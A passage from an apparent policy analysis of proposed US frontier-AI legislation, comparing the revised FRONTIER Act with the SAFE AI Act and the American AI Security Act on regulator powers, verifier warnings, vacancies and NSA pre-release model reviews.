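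Suppose verifiers recognise 80 per cent of imminent dangers, and the Secretary acts on 70 per cent of the correct warnings. The government would then stop 56 per cent of the dangers. If a second official could issue orders, and independently acted on 70 per cent of the correct warnings, the share would rise to 73 per cent (0.8 × 0.91). The second official would also issue some mistaken orders, so the power should be limited. For example, the Under Secretary could restrict a model for seven days if the Secretary had not answered a warning.

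An even simpler option would be to require the Secretary to answer every warning in writing within 72 hours and send the answer to the same four committees. This would keep a Secretary from hiding a wrong decision by staying silent, though it wouldn't prevent the decision itself.

### The November revision and rival bills

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, according to her statement on Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would make developers report more kinds of safety incident. Developers would also have to disclose any use of AI to build new AI with little human help (recursive self-improvement) and submit to audits of it. The disclosure and audits would address a danger that can arise entirely inside a company. The July bill already covers internal use but has no rules specifically for AI systems that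 build other AI systems.

The revision's effect on the regulator will depend largely on its full text. Senate confirmation would let legislators examine the nominee to head the regulator, though it could leave the post empty for months. A deputy with the legal power to act would reduce the risk from a vacancy. Government assignment of verifiers has the best experimental support of any change, from the Gujarat study. The power to order corrections would let the regulator deal with a serious weakness before it became an emergency. It would also give developers less reason to lobby against each decision, since fixing a safeguard usually costs much less than withdrawing a model.

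On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. States could adopt stronger protections. These aims are close to those of the FRONTIER Act, so the important differences will lie in who runs the system, who chooses the outside checkers and what happens when officials fail to act. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

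The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closer to a licensing system for models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. A government agency would therefore have the direct access to models that the FRONTIER Act reserves for verifiers. But the developer could release the model if the NSA missed its deadline, so the agency would need enough staff to finish its most difficult reviews on time.
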